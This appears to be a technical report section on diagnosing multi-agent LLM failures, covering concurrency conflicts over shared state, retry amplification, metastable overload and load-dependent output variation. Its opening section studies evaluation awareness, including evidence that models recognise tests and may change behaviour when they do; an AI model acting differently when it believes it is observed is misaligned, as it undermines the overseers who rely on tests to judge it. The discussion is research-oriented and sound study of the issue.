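### Signs that the model is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of production on all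 three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared 37 open models on six measures, including how well each model detected tests and how much the framing of a request changed its behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their answers, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

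No evidence yet links evaluation awareness to coordination failures. A model might check shared files more carefully if it suspects it is being tested, but this is a guess, and the other explanations are worth investigating first.

### Failures that only seem to be absent

Sometimes the failure still happens but is not recorded. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of runs to save storage. If a system keeps 1 percent of runs at random and twenty runs fail, the chance that it keeps none of them is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent. Sampling each agent separately is worse for conflicts between two agents, because the engineer needs both traces. A 10 percent sample would include both for only one conflict in a hundred.

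Recorders can also miss failures. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports a correction to its own released logger for Claude Code, which had never recorded a failed command. Claude Code issues one kind of event when a tool call succeeds and another when it fails, and the logger was registered only for successes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) lists the faults of a monitor that watched a production agent system. A code audit found that the monitor didn't recognise several of the status labels that jobs wrote when they failed. On a day when no job could parse its output, the monitor would have recorded no serious problem.

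To find such gaps, an engineer can cause a few harmless failures on purpose and check that each one appears in the records.

### A test that tells the causes apart

The engineer can tell these explanations apart by running the same task under several kinds of observation and comparing how often it fails. Every run should use the production build, the full number of agents and the same starting state.

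| Arm | What happens in it | If failures are rarer than with passive recording |
|---|---|---|
| Passive recording | A recorder watches from outside the agents' processes | (the baseline) |
| Synchronous logging | Each agent waits for its log entries to be complete | Logging is changing the timing |
| Automatic approval | Agents queue for a program that approves everything | Taking turns or waiting is hiding the failure |
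| Equal delay | Agents wait just as long, without a queue | Waiting alone is enough to hide it |
| Altered test cues | The surroundings look more like a test | The model may be responding to the cues |

One tool that could do the passive recording is AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to capture the text that passes between an agent and its model, as well as the agent's file and process operations. This requires no change to the agent's code. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4 to 4.9 percent, but these figures are rough because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without, and an agent's running time varies anyway. They also used it on a team of six sub-agents and found that competition for file locks was causing many retries.

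The approval program should answer one request at a time and take as long as the person it replaces, because instant answers would leave no queue. It should also pause the agents at the same points, and serve them in the same order, as when the failure disappeared. Since the program approves every request, a drop in failures can't come from good judgement. If failures return with the program but not with a real person, the person was probably catching the bad actions.

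For the delay arm, the engineer records how long each agent waited for approval, then makes agents pause for times drawn at random from those recorded. The average wait is the same, but the agents no longer go one at a time. If failures become less common with approval but not with the delay, taking turns was hiding the failure. If they become more common in both arms, the waits probably came between reading and acting, as they would have in the canary incident.

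The last arm should keep the task the same and change its surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separated the two by running tasks from its real use of Claude Code in a test environment, so that any difference in awareness came from the environment. Williams and colleagues found that the model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. An engineer could add cues like these to a production task, ideally in several versions, because Nayan and colleagues found that even a neutral rewording can change a model's answers.

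No arm directly tests for low fan-out or different settings, but the results across arms can point to either. If the failure appears at about the same rate in every arm, observation wasn't suppressing it, and it probably vanished because the debugging run used fewer agents. If the failure is missing even with passive recording while production keeps failing, the test system probably still differs from production. The engineer can then switch half of the differing settings to their production values, see whether the failure returns, and keep halving. Thirty settings would take about five rounds if only one of them matters, although each round needs enough runs to tell a real change from chance.

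The main burden of this comparison is the number of runs it needs. Suppose 71 percent of runs fail with passive recording. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 35 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an engineer needs about 26 runs in each arm. If only 17 percent fail to begin with, detecting a fall by half takes about 240 per arm. The comparison therefore takes fewer runs at the fan-out where failures are most common, and when it starts with whichever kind of observation made the failure disappear.

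The arms should run in random order over the same days, because the load on the model's servers changes from hour to hour. Splitting the passive runs into two random groups and comparing their failure rates shows roughly how much the rate varies by chance.

### Judging a run by its final state

The arms of the experiment produce different amounts of evidence. If the engineer looks for failures in the logs, the arm with the most logging may seem to fail most often because its records are better. Jarmak points out that, in general, changing the instruments between arms changes the measuring apparatus. Here the instruments are under test, so the engineer needs a measure of failure that doesn't depend on them.

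The engineer can look for the failure in the final state of the shared files, databases and servers. Before the first run, the engineer writes down conditions that every correct result must meet, whatever order the agents worked in. For a task with 200 parts, each part should be completed exactly once. For the canary incident, one condition would be that no program in the cluster uses the bad image. When all the agents have stopped, the engineer copies the state and runs the checks on the copy. This detects the bad canary without relying on a log or the agents' own reports.

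Every arm must use the same checks to decide whether a run failed, even where detailed logs are available. This also lets the engineer add an arm with no recorder. If that arm fails more often than the one with passive recording, the recorder is affecting the run.

The single-agent run from the factorial test can provide a clean result for comparison. Jarmak recommends a clean control like this for tests of crash recovery, along with checks for missing and duplicate effects. Agents word things differently and write different code for the same job, so the two final states will rarely be identical. The comparison should cover only the properties that have to match, such as which records exist, what the totals are and which tests pass.

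Some failures don't show in the final state. One agent may act on a stale value and another may later repair the damage, much as Claude's recovery from isolated mistakes helped hide the token-selection bug. Emails and payments leave the system, so the engineer has to count them where they arrive, such as in a test mailbox or a dummy payment account.

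## Identifying conflicts over shared state

Parallel agents that share state can each take sensible steps and still produce a wrong result together. The same is true of threads, the streams of instructions that run side by side in an ordinary program. Researchers have sorted thread bugs into a few classes, and most reported conflicts between agents fit into them. Classifying a conflict helps with diagnosis because each class leaves different evidence and needs a different repair.

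### Atomicity violations, order violations and deadlocks

*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. Thirty-one were deadlocks, in which threads usually wait for each other in a circle. Ninety-seven percent of the other 74 followed one of two patterns.

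In an atomicity violation, another thread interferes between steps that should happen as a unit. For example, a program checks that an account holds 100 dollars and then withdraws it, but another thread empties the account between the check and the withdrawal. In an order violation, one step should always come before another, but nothing enforces this. For example, a thread might use memory before another thread has set it up. Order violations made up 32 percent of the 74 bugs, so at least 65 percent were atomicity violations.

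Forcing a certain order between two threads was enough to trigger 96 percent of the 105 bugs, and for 92 percent that order involved at most four memory accesses. Servers like MySQL can run hundreds of threads, but the extra threads probably just gave these orderings more chances to occur.

Programmers fixed 73 percent of the non-deadlock bugs without using locks, for example by checking a condition before going ahead, reordering statements or redesigning a data structure. A lock can stop two threads from using the same data at once, but it doesn't determine which goes first, so it does little to prevent an order violation. Cursor also replaced its locks with a condition check.

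Many agent teams coordinate by passing messages, but that doesn't remove the problem either. In *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go* (2019), Tu, Liu and colleagues found that mistakes in message passing caused more of the bugs that left programs stuck than mistakes in protecting shared memory did.

The pattern also holds in operating systems. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 200 bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2023. About a quarter were deadlocks, and 90.7 percent of the rest were atomicity or order violations. One or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5 percent of all 200 bugs. But 27.5 percent appeared only when a particular interrupt (a signal that makes the processor pause its current work) arrived, and 45 percent could not appear in the virtual machines that the leading automated testing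 service uses. Agent systems also depend on outside events, such as a user's correction or an automatic deployment, so a test that leaves them out could miss conflicts too.

Both studies probably favor bugs that are easy to explain. The researchers searched for words such as "race" and "deadlock", and Lu and colleagues kept only reports with a clear account of the cause. In a random sample of 100 code changes, Gong and colleagues' search found three of the five that fixed concurrency bugs. Bugs that nobody recognized as concurrency bugs may well involve more threads. No comparable count seems to exist for AI agents, so the claim that two agents are usually enough is inferred from older software and supported by a few worked examples.

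### The same classes in agents

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, systems, defines several of these conflicts formally. Khan treats each operation by an agent as three phases: it reads some shared items, generates text for a while, and then writes. Suppose operation $i$ belongs to one agent and operation $j$ to another, and $j$ writes an item that $i$ has read. The first agent's operation is a "stale generation" if

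$$t^{\text{read}}_i < t^{\text{write}}_j < t^{\text{write}}_i$$

and the value that $i$ read differs from the value that $j$ wrote. This is a stale read, and it is an atomicity violation because the reading and the writing should have happened as a unit.

A lost update is usually an atomicity violation too. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each writes the whole file back. The second write erases the first agent's work, and neither agent gets an error.

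Tools can also change while an agent is working. Khan's "phantom tool" was on the agent's list when the agent planned but is gone by the time the agent calls it. As in the bank account example, the agent's action relies on an earlier check. A phantom tool should be easier to diagnose than a stale file, since calling a missing tool normally produces an error.

A correction that arrives too late is an order violation. Yang and colleagues describe one agent that broadcasts a plan, a second that sends a correction, and a third that starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it, because nothing makes it wait. The same kind of problem occurred in the experiment by Samway and colleagues, when lead agents ended a task before their sub-agents had reported.

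Comparing a failed run with runs in which the agents work one at a time won't reveal every late correction. If one agent finishes its whole job before another sends a correction, the run follows a valid serial order but gives the same wrong result as the failed run. A serializable system therefore rules out stale reads and lost updates that change the outcome, but it can still allow order violations, so the engineer has to specify separately which events must come first.

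Even a single agent's actions can take effect in a different order from the one it intended. Khan found this in LangGraph, whose standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one turn at the same time. The test task was to create a database, prepare and fill it, build a search index and then switch on live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 of its runs, and the steps took effect out of order in 22 of them. In the worst case, the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The component and the model's requests were real, but the tools and their delays were simulated, so the rate is weak evidence about real deployments.

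The conversation record looked normal because LangGraph lists results in the order the model requested them. An engineer reading it would see the database created first. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem, so changing the model can make this fault appear or disappear without changes to the surrounding code.

Agents can deadlock only if they wait for each other, and they mostly wait because someone has given them locks. When Lyu and colleagues ran the two agents from the canary incident with conventional locks, each agent waited for a lock that the other held, and the software had to abort and restart one of them. Agents that wait for each other's messages could also deadlock.

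Conflicts over shared state can occur with only one agent. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, Li, Bu and colleagues (2026) collected 158 bugs from 34 agents that work with images, sound or physical surroundings, and identified concurrency as one of seven root causes. In one pattern, the environment changes after the agent takes a snapshot of it, so the agent's next action no longer applies. In another, the agent takes its next snapshot before its last action has taken full effect. Li, Bu and colleagues call this an atomicity violation, although it looks more like an order violation under Lu and colleagues' definitions.

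This complicates the single-agent run in the factorial test. If users or other programs can change the shared state, a lone agent may also fail because of a stale read, so its failure does not rule out a conflict. The engineer should block outside changes during that run, or at least record them.

### Why the gap is longer for an agent

The time between an agent's read and its write ($w$ in the conflict formula) is long because it includes inference, often many rounds of it. Lyu and colleagues point out that whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the text it works from. The agent will treat that value as current in every later step unless it rereads the item or is told that the item has changed.

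A single early read can therefore cause an error hours later. An agent that lists a folder at the start of its session may still rely on that list after dozens of successful actions. The engineer should measure $w$ from the agent's last read of a value to its action on that value, because the time between one model call and the next tool call would miss most of this gap.

The long gap between reading and writing also means that locks keep other agents waiting for a long time, as Cursor's team found. Checking the value again just before writing causes less delay, but it protects only the items checked, and agents read far more than they write.

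### The canary incident step by step

Agent A was repairing services that used a bad image, while agent B was making a trial copy, or canary, of one of them, geo. The bad canary resulted from stale reads by both agents. The table shows the information each agent was working from as the run went on.

| Time | What happened | What A believed | What B believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A listed the services | Three services need repair | |
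| 4.5 s | B read geo's image, which was bad | Three services need repair | This is the image to copy |
| 6.1 s | B created the canary with that image | Three services need repair (now four) | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 s | A repaired its three services | The incident is over | The canary matches geo (now false) |

A method from database research checks whether a run like this could match some serial order. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B would have to come before A. But A listed the services before B added the canary, so A would also have to come before B. The two requirements form a cycle, which means the agents' reads and writes fit neither order. A cycle doesn't prove that the outcome is wrong, because the final state may still match that of a serial order. Here it didn't, since either order would have left the canary on the good image.

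The incident fits the pattern that Lu and colleagues found in threads. It involved two agents and four accesses, and it depended only on A listing the services before B created one, and on B reading geo's image before A repaired it. It also resembles the 34 percent of their non-deadlock bugs that involved more than one variable, because the conflict is visible only when the engineer looks at the image and the list of services together. A monitor on the image alone would have recorded B reading it and A later changing it, which is harmless if B goes first, while one on the list would have recorded A reading it and B later adding to it, which is harmless if A goes first.

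Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every read was accurate at the time. That seems slightly too strong. The interleaving created the fault, but when A's closing check listed the new canary, a more careful agent might have looked at its image and repaired it.

### Why separate files don't prevent it

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to change. Lyu and colleagues note that Claude Code's agent teams do this. It prevents most lost updates, because no two agents write to the same file. But the canary agents already followed this rule, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, and B still made a mistake because of what it read.

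The same thing happens in ordinary code. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads utils.py and writes main.py, which calls the function f_A, while agent B renames that function to func_A in utils.py. Each file has only one writer, but main.py calls a function that no longer exists.

Giving each agent a complete copy of the repository would not help by itself, because the two changes are in different files and Git would merge them without reporting a conflict. Running the tests after the merge would probably catch this mistake, since the program would fail when it tried to import the function. There is no such test for a canary that isn't yet taking traffic, and a live cluster generally can't be copied for each agent.

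Failures that persist after an engineer has separated the agents' files may therefore still come from conflicts. To check, the engineer can compare what each agent reads with what every other agent writes. The definition of conflicting tasks in UT Austin's slides includes conflicts between reads and writes, but a plan that divides up only the writes doesn't account for them.

### How common stale reads are, and when they matter

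Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three small workloads, using GPT-4o agents in the AutoGen framework. Stale reads occurred in 1 percent of sessions for one workload, 35 percent for another and 100 percent for the third.

The two extremes follow from how the workloads were built. In the first, a planner wrote a plan and an executor then carried it out, so there was almost no opportunity for a conflict. In the last, an editor and a reviewer both had to read the same document before either wrote to it, which made a stale read unavoidable. The 35 percent rate came from a chain of three agents that reported, prioritized and resolved a support ticket, and whose result depended on the order in which they happened to call their tools. Khan presents the rates as a test of the detector, not as an estimate for production systems.

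In a second experiment, Khan used six designs that were modeled on public examples for AutoGen and LangGraph and not built to cause conflicts. Five had no shared state that agents could change, and none of their 500 sessions contained a stale read. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 sessions contained a stale read. The agents took turns in all six designs, so a stale read evidently does not require simultaneous execution. It can happen if one agent's turn falls between another's reading and writing.

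Many of these stale reads may have been harmless. In one, the executor read that the task was to "plan and execute" the organization of a file storage system, and the planner later changed the wording to "continue executing". The detector counted a stale read because the text had changed, but the executor would probably have done the same thing with either wording.

To find out how often a stale value changes what an agent does, Khan gave agents the same context again and replaced only the old value with the current one. In a controlled task where the agent had to choose one of three priorities, the choice changed in 150 of 200 cases. In sessions from the first experiment, the effect depended on the agent's role:

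| Role | Decisions that changed with the current value |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, who assessed the document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, who resolved the ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, who wrote a definition | 0 of 100 |

In all of these sessions, the "old value" was an empty item that another agent had not filled in yet, so the sessions don't show what happens when an agent reads an outdated version. A language model judged whether the engineer's and editor's decisions had really changed, although a person who checked 60 of its judgments agreed with 59.

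An ordinary program that reads the wrong number will use it the same way every time, but an agent may ignore it or work out the answer from something else. A stale read shortly before a failure is therefore not enough to establish the cause. An engineer can repeat Khan's test by giving the agent its original context several times with the old value and several times with the current one, since the model's random sampling alone can change a decision. If the old value leads to the bad action much more often, the stale read probably contributed to the failure.

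It is easier to determine whether a system can have these conflicts at all. Khan examined sixteen common ways of arranging a team of agents and found six in which one agent could read an item while another was writing it. When Khan ran versions of those six with the agents working in parallel, every one produced stale reads in all 20 trials with each of three models. The other ten produced none. An engineer can make the same check without running the system, by listing what each agent reads and writes.

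### Lost updates in deer-flow and Letta

The best-documented example from a real product is in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In May 2026, someone reported that a to-do list was visible while the agents were working but disappeared when the run finished. The application uses LangGraph, which by default keeps only the last value written to a shared field. A later step sent an update with an empty to-do list, which replaced the full one.

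Khan reproduced the fault with two items in the list, and both vanished without an error. Adding a reducer, a function LangGraph uses to combine updates to a field, preserved both items. But the reducer then conflicted with a LangChain component that defined the same field incompatibly, and removing it brought the bug back.

The deer-flow bug shows how an agent framework can lose data silently, but it is weak evidence about load because a test with one run and no parallel agents could have found it. The step that erased the list ran after the steps that had filled it, so the loss did not depend on unlucky timing. Khan's reproduction uses no model and fails every time, which makes the bug a Bohrbug in Gray's terms.

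LangGraph raises an error when two parallel steps write to the same field and no reducer is defined. Khan found 34 outside projects with a bug report or proposed code change that mentioned this error. This shows that the conflict occurs in practice, but not how often. Searching for the error also misses writes that are lost silently, since they leave no message.

Khan tested parallel writes in Letta, a framework in which several agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four GPT-4o agents to read a shared plan and add their next steps at the same time. Eighteen of the 24 additions disappeared, an average of three out of four per round. This is what would happen if all four agents started from the same version and only the last write survived.

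Khan classifies these as lost updates without stale reads, because Letta gives each agent the current version of the block whenever it starts to generate text. But the block can change during generation, so the agents may well have been working from old versions. Refreshing the context before each step would not have caught changes made during the step.

### Coordination failures or concurrency faults?

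*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of failures in multi-agent systems, gives a different account of their causes. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure and is based on 150 traces that six experts read without a list of causes to look for. A model then used MAST to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a test sample.

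About 44 percent of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or did not notice that they had finished. Another 32 percent came from misalignment between agents, such as acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking, and the remaining 24 percent came from poor checking of the result. None of the 14 types is a conflict over shared state, although Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. To test some of their explanations, they gave the agents in one system, ChatDev, clearer roles, which improved its success rate by 9.4 percent with the same model and user prompt. Adding a check of the overall goal improved it by 15.6 percent. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the shares may be different today.

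Yang and colleagues argue that many failures of this kind are concurrency faults. Their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lists MAST's misalignment failures at 36.9 percent, slightly above the current figure, and gives their root cause as stale reads and inconsistent state. But Yang and colleagues assigned that cause themselves. MAST's labels describe how the agents behaved and don't record whether a value changed between an agent reading it and acting on it.

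MAST's breakdown of failures makes the assignment doubtful. The most common type of misalignment, at 13.2 percent of all failures, is an agent whose action doesn't match its own reasoning, which a stale read would not explain. The two types that look most like stale reads, going ahead on a wrong assumption and ignoring another agent's input, together make up 8.7 percent of failures. Many of those could have happened regardless of the order in which the agents acted.

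Khan checked part of this directly by running the stale-read detector on the public MAST traces, and found no stale reads in the 600 traces that the software could convert. The true rate would very likely be below 0.61 percent if those traces were a random sample, but they were not. The other 642 traces in the release used formats that the software couldn't handle, and most of them came from a single system. Khan also had to infer the shared items from tool names. The result is not surprising, because few of the converted traces had any shared item that one agent could read and another could change.

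Experiments that change how agents share state better support the position paper. In one that Yang and colleagues cite, a team of coding agents succeeded on 63.3 percent of tasks when each agent had its own copy of the repository and the system checked changes before merging them. Without that isolation, the team scored 55.5 percent, slightly below a single agent's 57.2 percent. One would expect this if conflicts were cancelling out the benefit of teamwork, although the checks before merging may have caught other mistakes too. Their other examples are less specific to conflicts. Removing a graph of dependencies between tasks cut one system's success rate from 22 to 10 percent, but such a graph also helps agents plan. In another system, parallel scheduling reduced the running time from 4,505 to 800 seconds, which shows that the system ran faster but not that it made fewer errors.

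Yang and colleagues also limit their claim to systems in which agents read or change shared state during long periods of inference. They accept that teams with separate inputs face less risk and may fail because of poor reasoning, planning or communication. Most of the MAST systems are closer to these teams, since their agents mainly hold conversations. The concurrency explanation is more plausible for swarms that edit one repository or manage one cluster, but MAST provides little evidence about those. Neither the 32 percent nor the 36.9 percent is therefore a sound estimate of how likely a conflict is. An engineer can judge that much better from what the agents in the failing system can read and write.

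### Symptoms of each class

An agent's own report is unreliable here, because both canary agents reported success and LangGraph's record showed events in the wrong order. Where possible, the checks below use file versions and times from the shared system.

| Symptom | Likely conflict | Class | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work would have been right for an earlier state | Stale read | Atomicity violation | Did the item change between the agent's last read and its action? |
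| An agent's change was saved and later vanished without an error | Lost update | Atomicity violation | Did a later write start from a version without that change? |
| A call fails because a tool from the plan is missing | Tool removed after planning | Atomicity violation | Was the tool available when the agent chose it? |
| An agent follows a plan that another agent has corrected | Late correction | Order violation | Did the agent act before the correction reached it? |
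| Every step succeeded, but a later step took effect first | Effects out of order | Order violation | When did the receiving service carry out each step? |
| Several agents stop making progress, with no error and little load | Circular waiting | Deadlock | What is each agent waiting for, and which agent holds it? |

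## Testing whether load changes what each agent receives

Agents can fail under load even when they share no state. A search tool that can serve five agents may time out for fifty, leaving them with missing or partial results. A busy model server may also return different text for the same input. Neither problem requires one agent to change another's data, so comparing what the agents read and write won't reveal it.

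Overload is the likelier cause and the easier one to check, because the overloaded service usually keeps a record of the requests it refused.

### How retries multiply requests

An overloaded service may respond too late, return only part of a result, or refuse the request with a rate-limit error because the caller has sent too many. The calling software usually tries again. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes retries as "selfish" because each one takes more of the server's time to improve one caller's chance of success. Retries work well when failures are rare and brief, but they add to the overload if that is what caused the failure.

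Retries multiply when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose an agent's tool call passes through the agent's loop, a gateway that forwards requests, and a client library that sends them. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one call can produce $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ requests. Fifty sub-agents making one call each can produce 1,350. In Amazon's example, which has five layers, one call can produce 243 requests.

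Three attempts is a realistic figure. It is the default in the client library from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and includes the first attempt. Other software may count only the retries, so a setting of three means four attempts, and three such layers can produce 64 requests per call.

The full 27 requests occur only if every attempt before the last one fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability $f$, the average number of requests per call is

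$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{26} = \frac{1 - f^{27}}{1 - f}.$$

| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests per call | Requests from 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 51 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 471 |
| 99% | 23.8 | 1,188 |
| 100% | 27 | 1,350 |

The extra requests arrive when the service is already failing most of the time, so a small test with a 1 percent failure rate shows almost no sign of the problem.

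An agent adds another layer of retries that configuration files don't control. After reading an error message, a model may call the tool again, perhaps with different wording, and each new call can produce up to 27 more requests. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, describes an agent whose retries count against a rate limit it has already exceeded, so it uses up its allowance without finishing any work. Sub-agents that share one account could use up each other's allowance in the same way. The blog recommends a limit of two or three retries per operation across all layers combined, and Amazon prefers to retry at only one layer.

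An engineer can measure the amplification by dividing the number of requests the service received by the number of calls the agents made. This requires the service's request count as well as the agents' logs, which may show only one slow call when the service received 27 requests.

The timing of calls matters as well as their volume, because sub-agents that start together may call a service, fail and retry at the same time. The usual precaution is to wait longer after each failure (backoff) and add a random amount to each wait (jitter). Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires both for every client that makes remote calls. For scheduled jobs, Amazon instead gives each machine a different delay that stays the same from run to run, so an overload or race condition recurs in a pattern that engineers can recognise. Basing each sub-agent's starting delay on its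 number could help with debugging a swarm in the same way.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Some systems stay overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and drew their examples from years of operating large systems. They noted that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

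Suppose a document service can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 60. A network fault stops it for thirty seconds. Callers time out and retry, making up to three attempts per request, so the load can rise to 180 requests per second. When the network recovers, the service still has more work than it can do. It spends part of its time on old requests whose callers have given up, while newer requests wait, time out and produce more retries. The network fault was the trigger, and the retries are what Bronson and colleagues call the sustaining effect.

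*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searches hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern and identifies 22 probable cases at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter described using inside information. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages, these figures don't show how common the pattern is among smaller failures.

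Huang and colleagues also derived a level of load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone. If extra requests are the only sustaining effect, that level is

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w},$$

where $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity and $w$ is the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load. With three attempts per call, the document service is safe below 33 requests per second. With 27, it is safe only below about 4. Above that level it may still recover, depending on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts.

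A swarm may be less vulnerable than a public website, because an agent usually waits for a reply before it continues. Fifty agents that make one call at a time can have at most fifty calls in progress. But this limit doesn't protect a service that keeps working on abandoned requests, and many agents run several tools at once.

In the Twitter case, engineers ran a peak-load test on a busy day. Queued requests used more memory, so the program spent more time clearing unused memory and less time serving the queue. The success rate fell below its target and stayed there for many minutes, until the engineers had reduced the load several times and restarted the service. In one Spotify outage, extra debug logging for requests that had timed out similarly made the overload worse.

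An engineer can test for this by raising the load in steps, lowering it through the same steps and comparing the two failure rates at each level. If forty agents work well before the peak and fail after it, the system hasn't recovered. In any experiment on the system, a run that follows an overloaded one may inherit its backlog, so the engineer should restart the services, or check that their queues are empty, before each run. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the dangerous conditions with queueing models and simulations, which would avoid some tests on a live service.

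### When a missing result looks like an empty one

Overload is hardest to recognise when the error disappears before it reaches the orchestrator. In the query about board members of S&P 500 technology companies, fifty sub-agents each research a few companies, and one sub-agent's search times out. The search tool catches the error and returns an empty list, which is also what it returns when a search finds nothing. The sub-agent reports that it found no board members for that company, and the orchestrator leaves the company out, although every component has reported success.

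The result looks like a reasoning mistake, so the engineer may rewrite the prompt. If the engineer repeats the search with no other agents running, it works, because the service is no longer busy.

A truncated result causes a similar problem. If a service returns the first 100 of 240 records without marking the list as incomplete, an agent may treat it as the whole list.

Adding agents makes incomplete runs more common even when the error rate per agent stays constant. If each sub-agent has a 2 percent chance of losing its result, about 8 percent of runs with four sub-agents and 64 percent of runs with fifty will be incomplete. The factorial test avoids this effect by keeping the total work the same. If the share of lost results per call still rises with fan-out, the service is probably overloaded.

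To make these losses visible, each tool and sub-agent should return a status with its data. The status should distinguish a search that finished and found nothing from one that failed or stopped early. The orchestrator should check that it has a completed result for every part of the task before combining the results.

A timeout can also cause duplicate results because, as Amazon's engineers point out, a request that timed out may still have taken effect. If an agent asks for a new server, gets no reply and asks again, it may get two. The service's log will show both requests coming from one agent, which distinguishes this from the similar-looking case of two agents duplicating each other's work. The usual fix is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the caller can attach the same identifier to each attempt, and the service can ignore any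 request whose identifier it has already handled.

### Why a model's output depends on batch size

A model's output can vary with load even if no request fails. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which can change with load.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1000, 1, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because it rounds 1001 down to 1000 and then rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1009. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, includes a test in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

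The order in which the chip adds numbers depends on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, which adds up the four numbers in each row of a table. Each row belongs to one request. With only one row, the kernel splits it between two of the chip's processors so that neither sits idle, and the chip adds the numbers in pairs. With four rows, each processor can take whole rows and add the numbers from left to right. The first request's total may therefore differ between the two cases, even though its numbers are the same.

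A model performs a vast number of such sums for every token. Its server batches whatever requests are active, so the batch size changes with the load.

Thinking Machines found that the operations models use to generate text don't depend on which processor finishes first. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical results. The unpredictable order in which processors finish is a common explanation for varying answers, but it isn't the cause. A server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't see or control what other users send.

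### How one token redirects an agent

These rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. To see how often that happens, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with the temperature set to zero so that the software always picked the highest-scoring token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times.

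All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

An answer rarely returns to its original course after such a split. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them on a server handling many requests together. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged again almost at once.

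Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were correct, but the change is more serious if the near tie is between two actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer support agent handling a refund dispute can look up the account, issue a credit or pass the case to a person. If two of these are almost equally likely, a rounding difference could change which tool the agent calls, and the later steps build on whatever that tool returns.

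But most agents don't run at temperature zero. They pick tokens at random, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of taking each of two actions will already choose differently from run to run. A rounding difference that raised one action's probability to 50.1 percent would change about one choice in a thousand. Load-dependent rounding is therefore a poor explanation for a failure that is common at high fan-out and rare at low fan-out, unless it shifts many choices toward that failure.

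### Whether outputs get worse under load

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *DETENT*. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the server load, from 8 problems at a time to 64, then to all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
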